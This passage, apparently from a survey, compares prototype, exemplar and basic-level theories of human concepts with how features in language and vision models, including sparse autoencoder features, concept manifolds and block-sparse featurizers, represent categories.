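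The cancellation requires both categories to use the same $c$, which assumes that they are equally varied. People don't always assume this. Hampton cites a finding by psychologist Lance Rips that people think a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon is more likely to be a watermelon, presumably because watermelons vary in size and basketballs hardly do. With a separate constant for each category, the difference becomes $c_B d_B^2-c_A d_A^2$, which still contains $(c_B-c_A)\lVert x\rVert^2$. The boundary is then curved, and no single linear probe can reproduce it. In the basketball case, spheres much smaller or much larger than a basketball should count as watermelons, so basketballs lie between two boundaries.

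### Regions without holes

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argues that natural concepts correspond to convex regions of a space of properties, meaning that if two items belong to a category, so does everything on the straight line between them. If two shades are both red, for example, so are the shades between them.

Simple prototype comparisons always produce convex regions. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ both score above zero on a linear rule $f$. Any point between them is $z=tx+(1-t)y$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and its score is $f(z)=t\,f(x)+(1-t)\,f(y)$, which is also above zero. With several prototypes, the points nearest to any one of them satisfy several such rules at once, so they also form a convex region.

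This makes convexity nearly useless as a test of a single linear feature, because every such feature, even one with a randomly chosen direction, has a convex region of activation. The idea is more useful for choosing a probe's training examples. Hampton describes a study in which four patients who had lost the ability to name things practised with either typical or atypical members of a category. Only practice with atypical members carried over to the rest of the category. Hampton suggests that widely spaced examples cover the whole region, while typical ones cover only its middle. A concept activation vector trained only on robins and sparrows might similarly fail to generalize to less typical birds.

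### Where typical and extreme members come apart

A prototype comparison and a typicality judgement can still rank items differently. Suppose A's prototype is $(2,0)$ and B's is $(0,0)$. An item's squared distance to B's prototype minus its squared distance to A's is then $4x_1-4$, where $x_1$ is the item's first coordinate.

| Item | Distance from A | Distance from B | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
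| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| (5, 0) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The item at $(2,0)$ is A's prototype and scores 4, while the item at $(5,0)$ is three units away from the prototype and scores 16. If the first coordinate were body size, A were dogs and B were mice, the linear rule would give its highest scores to animals far larger than any dog. This is reasonable for telling dogs from mice, since a huge animal is not a mouse, but it is wrong as a measure of how good an example of a dog the animal is.

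Using plain distances instead of squared ones doesn't solve the problem. The boundary stays in the same place, but $d_B-d_A$ is 2 at both $(2,0)$ and $(5,0)$, so the perfect example and the extreme one now get the same score. Only a rule that measures closeness to A alone would favour the perfect example.

People's judgements are closer to the linear rule than this example suggests. Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance score is linear. If $x$ lists the attributes an item has as ones and those it lacks as zeros, the item's score is $20\,a\cdot x$, where $a$ is the average of the 20 items' lists. The squared distance from $x$ to $a$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot x+\lVert a\rVert^2$, where $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the item's number of attributes. Rosch and Mervis found that this number was roughly the same for all items in a category, so items with higher scores were closer to the prototype.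 Attributes are also either present or absent, so an item cannot have wheels to an extreme degree.

One of Rosch and Mervis's experiments also shows that people judge a member more typical when it is less like the members of a rival category. Students learned to sort strings of letters into two categories and then ranked the strings in each by typicality. The strings of one category can be arranged so that each differs from the next by one letter, with the most central strings in the middle. When the two categories shared no letters, the students ranked the middle strings as most typical. They then taught new students the same strings alongside a category that shared some of those letters. The table gives the two measures for this second case, treating each string as a list of the letters it contains.

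| String | Squared distance from its own prototype | Linear score against the other category |
|---|---|---|
| JXPHM | 3.06 | 5 |
| XPHMQ | 1.72 | 6 |
| PHMQB | 1.06 | 6 |
| HMQBL | 1.06 | 5 |
| MQBLF | 1.72 | 3 |
| QBLFS | 3.06 | 0 |

The top three strings mirror the bottom three in distance from their own prototype, so the two groups should be equally typical if typicality depends on that distance. The students found the top three clearly more typical, as the linear score predicts. Typicality did not differ significantly among those three, which also fits the linear score better. Only ten people learned these strings, so the evidence is limited, but it counts against treating every departure from the centre as a fault in a feature.

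A linear feature is therefore most likely to mislead when properties come in degrees, or when items differ in how much total activity they produce. Even then, the most extreme member of a category is sometimes also the most typical. Hampton reports research by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou showing that typicality ratings also reflect how well an item serves a purpose. The best example of a diet food has as few calories as possible, so a feature that responded most to such foods would match people's judgments of which are most typical.

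### The test for a feature

The test is whether a feature's activation ranks a category's members as people's typicality ratings do. A researcher puts each item into the same neutral sentence, records the feature's activation on the item's word, and computes the rank correlation with the ratings. Suppose that people rank five birds in the order robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken, penguin, while a feature ranks them eagle, robin, sparrow, penguin, chicken. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 for the five birds in the people's order. With $n$ items and a rank difference $\delta_i$ for each,

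$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 8}{5\times 24}=0.6$$

A feature can separate birds from everything else perfectly and still have a correlation of zero, because sorting and ranking are different tasks.

The researcher also has to choose the feature before looking at the ratings. If a category has 20 items and an SAE has 16,000 features, a handful of features with random activations would correlate above 0.7 with the ratings by chance. The researcher can avoid this problem by first choosing the feature that best separates members from non-members, and only then comparing its ranking of the members with the ratings.

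### What language models' representations show

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a related comparison on a much larger scale. They combined data from two of Rosch's studies with McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which gave 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared this data with more than 40 language models, from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and with older word embeddings. For each language model, they used the *static embedding* (a word's embedding before any context affects it) and the activity in later layers.

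To test category boundaries, Shani and colleagues grouped the items by their embeddings, into as many groups as there were human categories. They then computed adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the groups match the human categories perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The average across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. The score for static embeddings is less certain, because the paper gives an average of about 0.45 but no static model in its detailed table scores above 0.29 on any of the three datasets.

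To test typicality, they measured the cosine similarity between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with the human ratings. These are some of the correlations for static embeddings:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
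| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The correlations were generally even weaker in the layers that best recovered the category boundaries. Translating the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian didn't strengthen them either.

Word2Vec learned only from which words occur near each other, yet it did better than most of the far larger models. So ordinary text contains some information about typicality, and the large models may well have learned it too. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a single direction that ordered birds by typicality would have little effect on it if the other directions carried unrelated information. Weak correlations therefore don't rule out a feature that tracks typicality.

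It is also unclear whether Shani and colleagues measured similarity to the category's name, as in their text, or to the centre of a group of items, as in their table captions. Only the centre is a prototype in the sense of an average. They used no SAE features and left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings outsiders cannot access.

They conclude more broadly that language models compress information aggressively while people keep more nuance. They score a grouping by adding the information that an item's group gives about which item it is to the average squared distance of items from their group's centre. Lower scores are better, and groups computed from a model's embeddings scored better than human categories. But k-means, which forms these groups, minimises those same squared distances. This put the human categories at a disadvantage, so the comparison gives little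 evidence of how people and models differ.

### Typicality in sparse autoencoder features

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used SAEs to repeat the comparison on eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Gemma 3. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and listed the SAE features active on it. They measured how similar two words were by how much their lists overlapped, as Filus and Pokuciński did for images.

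This measure recovered category boundaries about as well as the models' raw activity, or somewhat worse. For Llama, the best layer scored 0.43 with raw activity and 0.30 with SAE features. For three of the five Gemma models, the best SAE did slightly better than raw activity. The correlations with human typicality were close to zero in most categories for every model and SAE that Bolik and colleagues used. However, words with similar activity in the model tended to share features.

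SAE training thus doesn't seem to reveal a human typicality ranking hidden in the raw activity, at least not in which features are active. But Bolik and colleagues discarded the activation strengths, so a bird feature that responded strongly to "robin" and faintly to "penguin" would count as equally active on both. They also compared all the active features at once, so a few good bird features could be lost among many that respond to the sentence or to the word's spelling. Neither their study nor Shani's establishes whether a single category feature responds more strongly to more typical members.

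### Odd numbers

Even a strong correlation might not show that a feature is a concept. The psychologists Sharon Lee Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, as readily as they do with fruit. Yet being odd has an exact definition, and 447 is no less odd than 3. If people give graded ratings even for a concept with a definition, the ratings can't show that a concept is a prototype.

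Hampton accepts this point about ratings. People asked to rank examples use whatever difference they can find, which may be similarity for birds, usefulness for tools, and familiarity or simplicity for numbers. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more similar to other names. Hampton responds by looking beyond ratings to effects on behaviour that familiarity cannot explain.

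One of Hampton's experiments separated the effect of typicality on categorisation speed from the effect of how easily a word comes to mind. Some of the words differed in typicality but came to mind equally often when people listed members of the category. For birds, these included the typical "nightingale" and "dove" and the atypical "ostrich" and "penguin". Other words were equally typical but differed in how often they came to mind. When the non-members included confusing cases such as "bat", the effect of typicality on response times grew, but the effect of coming to mind easily did not. When people first classified some of the words under a broader category, such as animals, the effect of coming to mind easily shrank and the effect of typicality stayed the same. Typicality is therefore more than a strong association between two words.

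The same kind of design would improve the test for features. A feature that responds more to "robin" than to "emu" may only reflect how often the words appear in the training text. If the difference remains for equally common words, it is better evidence of a prototype. Odd numbers could serve as a control. A feature for oddness that responds more to 3 than to 447 still represents oddness, so its ranking of examples would be a poor reason to accept or reject it.

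### Pet fish

Another objection is that prototypes don't combine the way concepts must. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is perhaps a trout, but a typical pet fish is a guppy, which is a poor example of both a pet and a fish. The prototype of "pet fish" is therefore not simply built from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". The philosopher Jerry Fodor generalized this objection. In Hampton's reconstruction, Fodor argues that the meaning of a complex thought depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Concepts are those parts, so they must combine in this way. Because prototypes do not, Fodor concludes that concepts are not prototypes.

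Proponents of prototypes can answer that people's concepts don't combine so neatly either. In Hampton's studies, people said that chess is not a sport but is a sport which is a game, and that a tent is not a dwelling but is a dwelling which is not a building. When they judged whether pictures showed a "happy child", a more childlike face could look less happy and still qualify. In logic, looking more childlike can't make up for not looking happy enough. A rule that adds the activations of two features and applies one threshold to the total would allow this trade-off.

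Adding a pet score to a fish score doesn't explain the guppy, though. The sum would favour whatever has the highest total, and nothing in either score suggests a small fish in a bowl. One account is that people pool the properties of both prototypes, drop those that clash, such as being cuddly, and add what they remember about actual pet fish. The last step uses knowledge that neither prototype contains.

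Fodor accepts that concepts have prototypes but denies that they are prototypes. On his view, a feature that tracks typicality would show that the model has a prototype, which people have along with the concept, and a feature that doesn't track typicality could still represent the concept itself. Hampton allows that both might exist, with prototypes as people's imperfect understanding of a concept whose content depends on the outside world.

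SAE features do not combine by simple addition either. Bolik and colleagues reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel". They tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20 to 60 per cent of the features active on the noun alone, and longer descriptions lost more. In artificial data built from known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected features, so the method can preserve them. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had already used some of them. For the rest, it is unclear whether the model represents a yellow shovel differently from a shovel or the SAE encodes the same content with different features.

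## Exemplar theory: concepts that no single direction captures

Exemplar theory holds that people remember individual members of a category, called exemplars, and compare new items with those instead of with a prototype. Someone can recognise a second penguin as a bird because it resembles the first one they saw, even though penguins are very different from the average bird. A category defined by its remembered members can have almost any shape in a network's activity, so there may be no single direction that captures it.

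### Summed similarity to remembered members

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential exemplar model, the *context model*, in 1978. It computes the similarity between a new item and a remembered one by multiplying together one factor for each property. The factor is 1 if the items match on that property and a number $s$ between 0 and 1 if they differ, so two items that differ on two properties have a similarity of $s^2$. An item's similarity to a category is the sum of its similarities to all the remembered members.

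In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky extended the model to properties that come in degrees, such as size. His *generalized context model* treats items as points and makes similarity fall with distance. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, use a version in which the similarity of a new item $y$ to category A is

$$S(y,A)=\sum_{x\in A}\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_k w_k\,(y_k-x_k)^2\Big)$$

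Here $x$ runs over the remembered members of A and $k$ over the properties. The number $\beta$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The attention weights $w_k$ are positive, sum to 1, and set how much each property counts. A mushroom picker, for example, might learn to attend to the colour of the gills and ignore the size of the cap. The choice rule then turns similarities into probabilities:

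$$P(A\mid y)=\frac{S(y,A)^\gamma}{\sum_C S(y,C)^\gamma}$$

The denominator sums over all the available categories. With $\gamma=1$, people choose each category in proportion to its similarity to the item. With a large $\gamma$, they nearly always choose the most similar category, and with $\gamma$ near 0, they guess.

### Four points that no line separates

Suppose category A contains small white shapes and large black ones, coded as (0,0) and (1,1), and category B contains small black shapes and large white ones, coded as (0,1) and (1,0). Both categories have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so a prototype model performs at chance on every item.

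No linear rule does better. For any rule $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the sums $f(0,0)+f(1,1)$ and $f(0,1)+f(1,0)$ both equal $w_1+w_2+2b$, so the rule can't be positive on both members of A and negative on both members of B.

The exemplar model can sort all four. With $\beta=4$ and attention weights of 0.5 each, the similarity of two items is $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the ordinary distance between them. These are the similarities for the item (0,0):

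| Remembered item | Category | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | A | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | A | 2 | 0.018 |
| (0,1) | B | 1 | 0.135 |
| (1,0) | B | 1 | 0.135 |

With $\gamma=1$, the probability of choosing A is 1.018/(1.018 + 0.271), or about 0.79. With $\gamma=2$, it rises to 0.93. The other three items have the same probabilities of being sorted correctly.

The result depends on multiplying the factors. If similarity were just the number of matching properties, (0,0) would score 2 + 0 against A and 1 + 1 against B, which is a tie. It also depends on attention to both properties. Let $s_1$ be the similarity of two items that differ only in the first property, and $s_2$ the same for the second. The item's similarity to A minus its similarity to B is then

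$$(1+s_1s_2)-(s_1+s_2)=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$$

This difference is positive as long as both properties get some attention. If one gets none, its $s$ is 1 and the difference is zero, so a person who looked only at size could never learn these categories.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Medin and Schaffer tested people on categories for which the two theories make different predictions. Each item had four properties with two possible values, written here as a string of ones and zeros. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The table compares two members of A, again using a similarity of 0.135 for each difference.

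| Item | Squared distance from A's average | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Exemplar model's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 1010 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

Items 1110 and 1010 are equally far from B's average, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier. But 1110 differs in only one property from two members of B, while 1010 has two such neighbours in A and none in B. People made fewer errors on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts. Later experiments showed that people with enough training can learn boundaries too complicated for a prototype model. Exemplar models can also use the same stored items to explain how people recognise things they have seen before.

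In 2000 J. David Smith and John Paul Minda re-examined 30 sets of results from this nine-item design. They found that a prototype model fitted about as well as the exemplar model once they added memorisation of the training items to it. They argued that using nine items in two poorly separated categories encourages memorising, and that the results are weak evidence about categories like bird. In their own experiments, prototype models did better when categories were larger and better separated, especially early in learning. Nosofsky and colleagues disputed their analyses.

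People who try to memorise specific examples may still form a summary of the category. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, 71 people learned which animals went with which scenes, a task the researchers expected to favour exemplars. A prototype model best fitted the later category judgements of 41 people, while an exemplar model best fitted those of 14. Most of the rest seemed to guess.

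Murphy raised a broader doubt in 2016, when he asked whether there is an exemplar theory of concepts. Exemplar models predict how people sort items in an experiment, but Murphy argued that nobody had extended them to most of what concepts do. People learn general facts, such as that whales are mammals, without meeting a particular whale. They also know that every bulldog is a dog and every dog is an animal, and it is unclear whether a remembered bulldog should be stored once or separately as a bulldog, a dog and an animal. Exemplar theory is therefore better supported as an account of category boundaries than of concepts, which limits its use as a standard for features.

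### Half a million judgements of photographs

Most of these experiments used simple artificial items. Battleday and colleagues instead collected CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgements of 10,000 photographs. Each of 2,570 participants sorted 200 images into ten categories, including bird, cat and ship, and each image received about 50 judgements. The original images are only 32 pixels wide, so some are ambiguous, and the models had to predict how people's answers would be split among the categories.

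A model of categorisation represents each image as a list of numbers. Battleday and colleagues tried raw pixels, a traditional summary of edge directions, a network trained without category labels, and the last-layer activity of two image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet. The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. In an earlier version of the study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), activity from the classifiers roughly halved the models' error (negative log-likelihood).

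The earlier version concluded that prototype models outperform exemplar models on the classifiers' activity. The published version says only that the two are comparable, which seems the safer reading. Its best prototype model was about 2 per cent better than the exemplar model at predicting people's second most common answer, and 3 per cent better than the classifier's own output. It is still surprising that the two were so close, because the exemplar model compared each image with 1,000 members of every category, while the prototype model used only one average per category.

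Exemplar models had a small lead in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), which covered only birds and planes. The study used 302,778 human judgements of about 2,000 images and took image features from three layers of a version of AlexNet. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the share of people who chose each answer. Because people disagreed with one another, this correlation can reach only about 0.77.

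| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, using plain distance to the averages | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Prototype, with a linear boundary fitted to human judgements | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Exemplar, with fitted attention weights | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The exemplar model did almost as well on the first layer as on the last, while the simplest prototype model did much better on the last. In the last layer, the best log-likelihoods were −156,442 for exemplars and −160,062 for prototypes (closer to zero is better). The classifier's own output scored −168,152.

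### Why the representation decided the result

A classifier learns to arrange images so that a linear boundary in its last layer separates the categories. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement should favour prototypes. The four points show how. Suppose a network computes a third property, which is 1 if the first two values agree and 0 if they differ. The members of A become (0,0,1) and (1,1,1), and those of B become (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). The category averages now differ, a prototype model sorts every item correctly, and the third coordinate is a direction for category A. Capturing the same category therefore takes exemplars in one layer but only a single direction in the next.

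Training can't be the whole explanation, since prototype models with fitted weights also did as well as exemplar models on raw pixels and edge directions. The number of dimensions matters too. Battleday and colleagues simulated categories of increasing complexity. With few dimensions, as in most laboratory studies, exemplar models came to outperform prototype models on complicated categories as they saw more examples, but the two did equally well with many dimensions, because there are then many more ways to separate the same items with a flat boundary.

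Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, trained networks that learned the features and the category model together, instead of taking features from an already trained classifier. They then compared the networks with the human judgements in CIFAR-10H. With one network design, the average error was 0.78 for an ordinary classifier, 0.57 for an exemplar model, 0.55 for a prototype model and 0.45 for a model with several centres per category. With another design, the three category models were almost tied, at 0.72 to 0.74. About ten centres per category, out of a possible 5,000, fitted people's judgements best.

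Psychologists have proposed similar compromises. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes the Varying Abstraction Model, in which some exemplars merge into summaries and others remain separate. If a network represented birds this way, a researcher might find separate features for songbirds, waterfowl and penguins, but no feature for birds in general.

### When a missing direction is not a missing concept

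Failing to find a bird direction in a layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The layer may contain no information about birds, or it may contain the information in a form that no linear rule can detect. A researcher can distinguish these cases by fitting both a linear probe and an exemplar model to the layer's activity on labelled inputs, then testing both on new inputs. If only the exemplar model classifies the new inputs accurately, the layer separates birds from other things but has no single direction for them. Like any probe, an exemplar model may find information that the network never uses, and its flexibility makes this more likely.

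The members of a concept may also lie along a curve or surface, which researchers call a *concept manifold*. Suppose that a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, centred on zero. A direction pointing at Wednesday gives these values:

| Day | Value along the Wednesday direction |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 0.62 |
| Monday, Friday | −0.22 |
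| Saturday, Sunday | −0.90 |

If an SAE feature had this direction and replaced negative values with zero, it would be active for three of the seven days, and a labeller might call it "midweek". No direction in the plane of the circle is positive for all seven days, because the seven values always sum to zero. But every day is the same distance from the centre, so that distance can indicate that the text mentions a day, while the angle shows which day. The model might also have a separate direction for days in general, so finding a circle doesn't rule out a linear feature for the broader concept.

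### Whether sparse autoencoders capture the surfaces

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a day, a colour, an age or a temperature, and found that the model's activity formed smooth curves and surfaces. The model also seems to use these curves and surfaces. When the researchers moved the activity gradually from the centre of the Wednesday examples to the centre of the Thursday ones, the model's answer probabilities changed smoothly.

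Bhalla and colleagues say an SAE *captures* a surface if a small, fixed group of its features can rebuild every point on it. The group should have no more features than the number of dimensions the surface occupies, which is two for a flat circle. An SAE can also rebuild the surface accurately without capturing it. Separate features may each cover their own stretch, which they call shattering, or many partly redundant features may overlap, which they call dilution.

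To see which of these happens, they trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text and kept only those that reconstructed the activity well. For each surface, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the surface occupied, so none of the SAE types captured the surfaces compactly. On the surface representing years, many features responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Each is a reasonable feature, but a researcher who examined them one at a time would miss that together they locate a year.

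Grouping the features afterwards can partly recover the surface. Features that cover neighbouring stretches needn't point in similar directions, so comparing directions doesn't work well. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a model from physics, the Ising model, to estimate which features tend to switch on together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of active features a probability

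$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

$h_i$ reflects how often feature $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$. A strongly negative link can be as informative as a positive one, since a Monday feature and a Thursday feature belong together but are rarely active at once. Grouping strongly linked features recovered temperature, colours, political bias and an unexpected surface for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

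### Features made of several directions

Another solution is to make the unit of explanation larger from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced *block-sparse featurizers*, which resemble SAEs but switch whole groups of directions on and off. Each block $g$ has a few directions, the rows of a matrix $D_g$, and a list of coordinates $z_g$ for each input. Only the set $K$ of blocks with the longest lists of coordinates, measured by $\lVert z_g\rVert$, contributes to the reconstruction (one of the three versions shrinks weak blocks to zero instead of keeping a fixed number):

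$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in K} z_g D_g$$

If a block represented the circle of days, the norm $\lVert z_g\rVert$ would show whether a day is present, and the direction of $z_g$ would show which day.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, made by adding together points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block reconstructed between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in its matching shape, compared with about 53 per cent for a single SAE feature. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because one direction can't trace a circle.

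A fairer comparison gives the SAE a chance to combine its features. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, used 128 artificial shapes and grouped the SAE's features after training. They also varied whether the shapes appeared independently or tended to appear together. The numbers are the average share of variation recovered:

| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
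|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features, best grouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| One block | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks have a smaller advantage when compared with grouped features, but the advantage grows when shapes occur together, as concepts do in real text and images. Blocks still split some shapes in two, and the shapes affected varied between training runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore made blocks with overlapping directions compete, so that only one could represent a given input. On data where shapes occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. In real image models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

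Fel and colleagues also found a single block that covers curves at every angle in the image network InceptionV1. Researchers had previously identified separate neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle, and SAEs had added more such detectors. In the image model DINOv3, another block tracked how brightly the sun lit an object, across twelve computer-generated objects. Blocks in DINOv3 used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use up to 16. Fel and colleagues doubt that the method will transfer directly to language, so these results don't yet show how to fix the scattered features in Llama.

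A block may also contain more than one concept. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used outlines of objects in photographs to guide the training of 75 blocks for DINOv3. To test coherence, they showed a language model pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block. The regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object type or material, in 93.4 per cent of pairs. The figure was 67.9 per cent for blocks trained with the same object labels but without a starting point based on those objects or automatic adjustment of the training goals.

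Part of this coherence comes from the people who drew the outlines, so it is weaker evidence about which concepts the model has by itself. Chang and Krutsylo therefore also tested categories they had left out of the guidance. The best single block for each category detected 66.1 per cent of image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2 per cent without the special starting point and adjustment. Both methods gave false alarms on about 5 per cent of other crops. The guidance improved detection even for categories it did not include, but the best block still missed about a third of the crops containing the object.

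### What the exemplar standard excludes

If any set of remembered items can define a concept, almost anything meets the standard. With a large enough $\beta$, each stored item resembles only itself, and an exemplar model can reproduce any division of the items into categories. There are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square as A or B. A linear rule can produce 14 of them, all except the arrangement in the example and its reverse, while the exemplar model can produce all 16. "Coffee", "coffin" and "coffer" would therefore qualify as a concept as readily as "coffee", "espresso" and "latte".

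Requiring a single direction is not much stricter in a large network. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a linear rule can divide $n+1$ points in any way, unless they all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B's activity has 4,096 dimensions at each layer, so a researcher with 4,000 labelled words could find a direction that separates a random half of them from the rest.

New examples therefore provide most of the evidence under either standard. The exemplar model of the four-point category fails on them. If it has never seen (0,0), the only member of A it remembers is (1,1), and its probability of assigning (0,0) to A falls from 0.79 to 0.06. The model had memorised four answers and learned nothing that would extend to a fifth. A circle of days of the week does better if a researcher can fit it to six days and predict the position of the seventh.

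A simplicity requirement excludes more. Fel and colleagues compared methods by the number of bits needed to describe the model's activity, counting the choice of blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and the directions. Choosing 4 blocks out of 256 takes about 27 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 12 directions individually from 768 takes about 86 bits. Larger blocks need more coordinates, which eventually cancels the saving. For DINOv3, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. An arbitrary collection of words would gain little from such a scheme, because it has no description shorter than the list itself. But words that begin with "coff" have a very short description, and the rule also covers words that nobody has listed.

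## How general or specific a feature should be: the basic-level findings

Robin, bird and animal all have short descriptions, so simplicity doesn't determine how general a concept should be. A robin in a photograph belongs to all three categories, and an SAE could have a feature for any of them. But most people would say the photograph shows "a bird". Psychologists call the middle level that people prefer the *basic level*. This suggests we could also judge a feature by whether it divides the world about as finely as people do.

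### How psychologists found the basic level

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, observed that properties come in clusters. Things with feathers usually have wings, and things with fur usually don't. They argued that people want to predict many properties from a category's name, which favours narrow categories, but also want to ignore differences that don't matter, which favours broad ones. The basic level is the broadest level at which members still have a lot in common.

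In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of objects named at three levels. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. The table shows the number of shared attributes for six of the nine hierarchies. Each middle or narrow figure is an average over several categories, and the table names one of them.

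| Example | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing, shirt, dress shirt | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree, maple, silver maple | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Going from furniture to chair adds seven attributes, while going from chair to kitchen chair adds less than one. The students listed many attributes for "tree" and "bird" but few extra ones for particular kinds, so tree and bird were the basic level for them. The researchers had expected the basic level to be one step lower, at maple and sparrow.

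These lists might reflect how people store words rather than what the objects are like. To test this, Rosch and colleagues asked two people to describe 20 actual examples of each of nine categories, such as chairs at home and fish in an aquarium or a book. Their descriptions included every attribute the researchers checked from the students' corrected lists, plus about one new attribute per category.

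In the second experiment, students described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted as shared if at least four of 20 students mentioned it at the same point in the same activity. Furniture had one shared movement, chairs and similar categories had 11.7 on average, and narrower categories had 12.3. People turn, bend their knees and lower themselves onto almost any chair, but they have no general way of using furniture.

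Two experiments compared shapes. Rosch and colleagues traced outlines from pictures, adjusted them to the same size and orientation, and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 basic-level categories, members overlapped more with each other than with other members of the broader category. Narrower categories increased the overlap further, but by much less. The researchers also averaged pairs of outlines and asked students what each resulting drawing showed. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students named it correctly for 25 of 32 drawings on average. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a table, students chose the right broad category for 11 of 32, and they did no better than chance when they hadn't recognised one of the original objects.

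Eight further experiments examined how people use these categories. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) describes one in which people saw pictures in quick succession and wrote down what each showed. They wrote basic names like "table" more often than "furniture" or "coffee table". In another, people heard a category name and then decided whether a picture belonged to it. They decided fastest when the name was basic.

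Rosch and colleagues also found that children sort and name objects at the basic level first. Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, cite later work with similar results. Children were nearly perfect with basic categories from about two and a half years old, but mastered narrower ones only at about five and a half. Three-month-old infants could distinguish pictures of tables from those of chairs or beds, but showed no sign of distinguishing furniture from vehicles. Infants that young have no words, so the basic level isn't only a habit of naming. They may be responding only to shape, though, since objects in the same basic category have similar outlines.

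### Experts and other cultures

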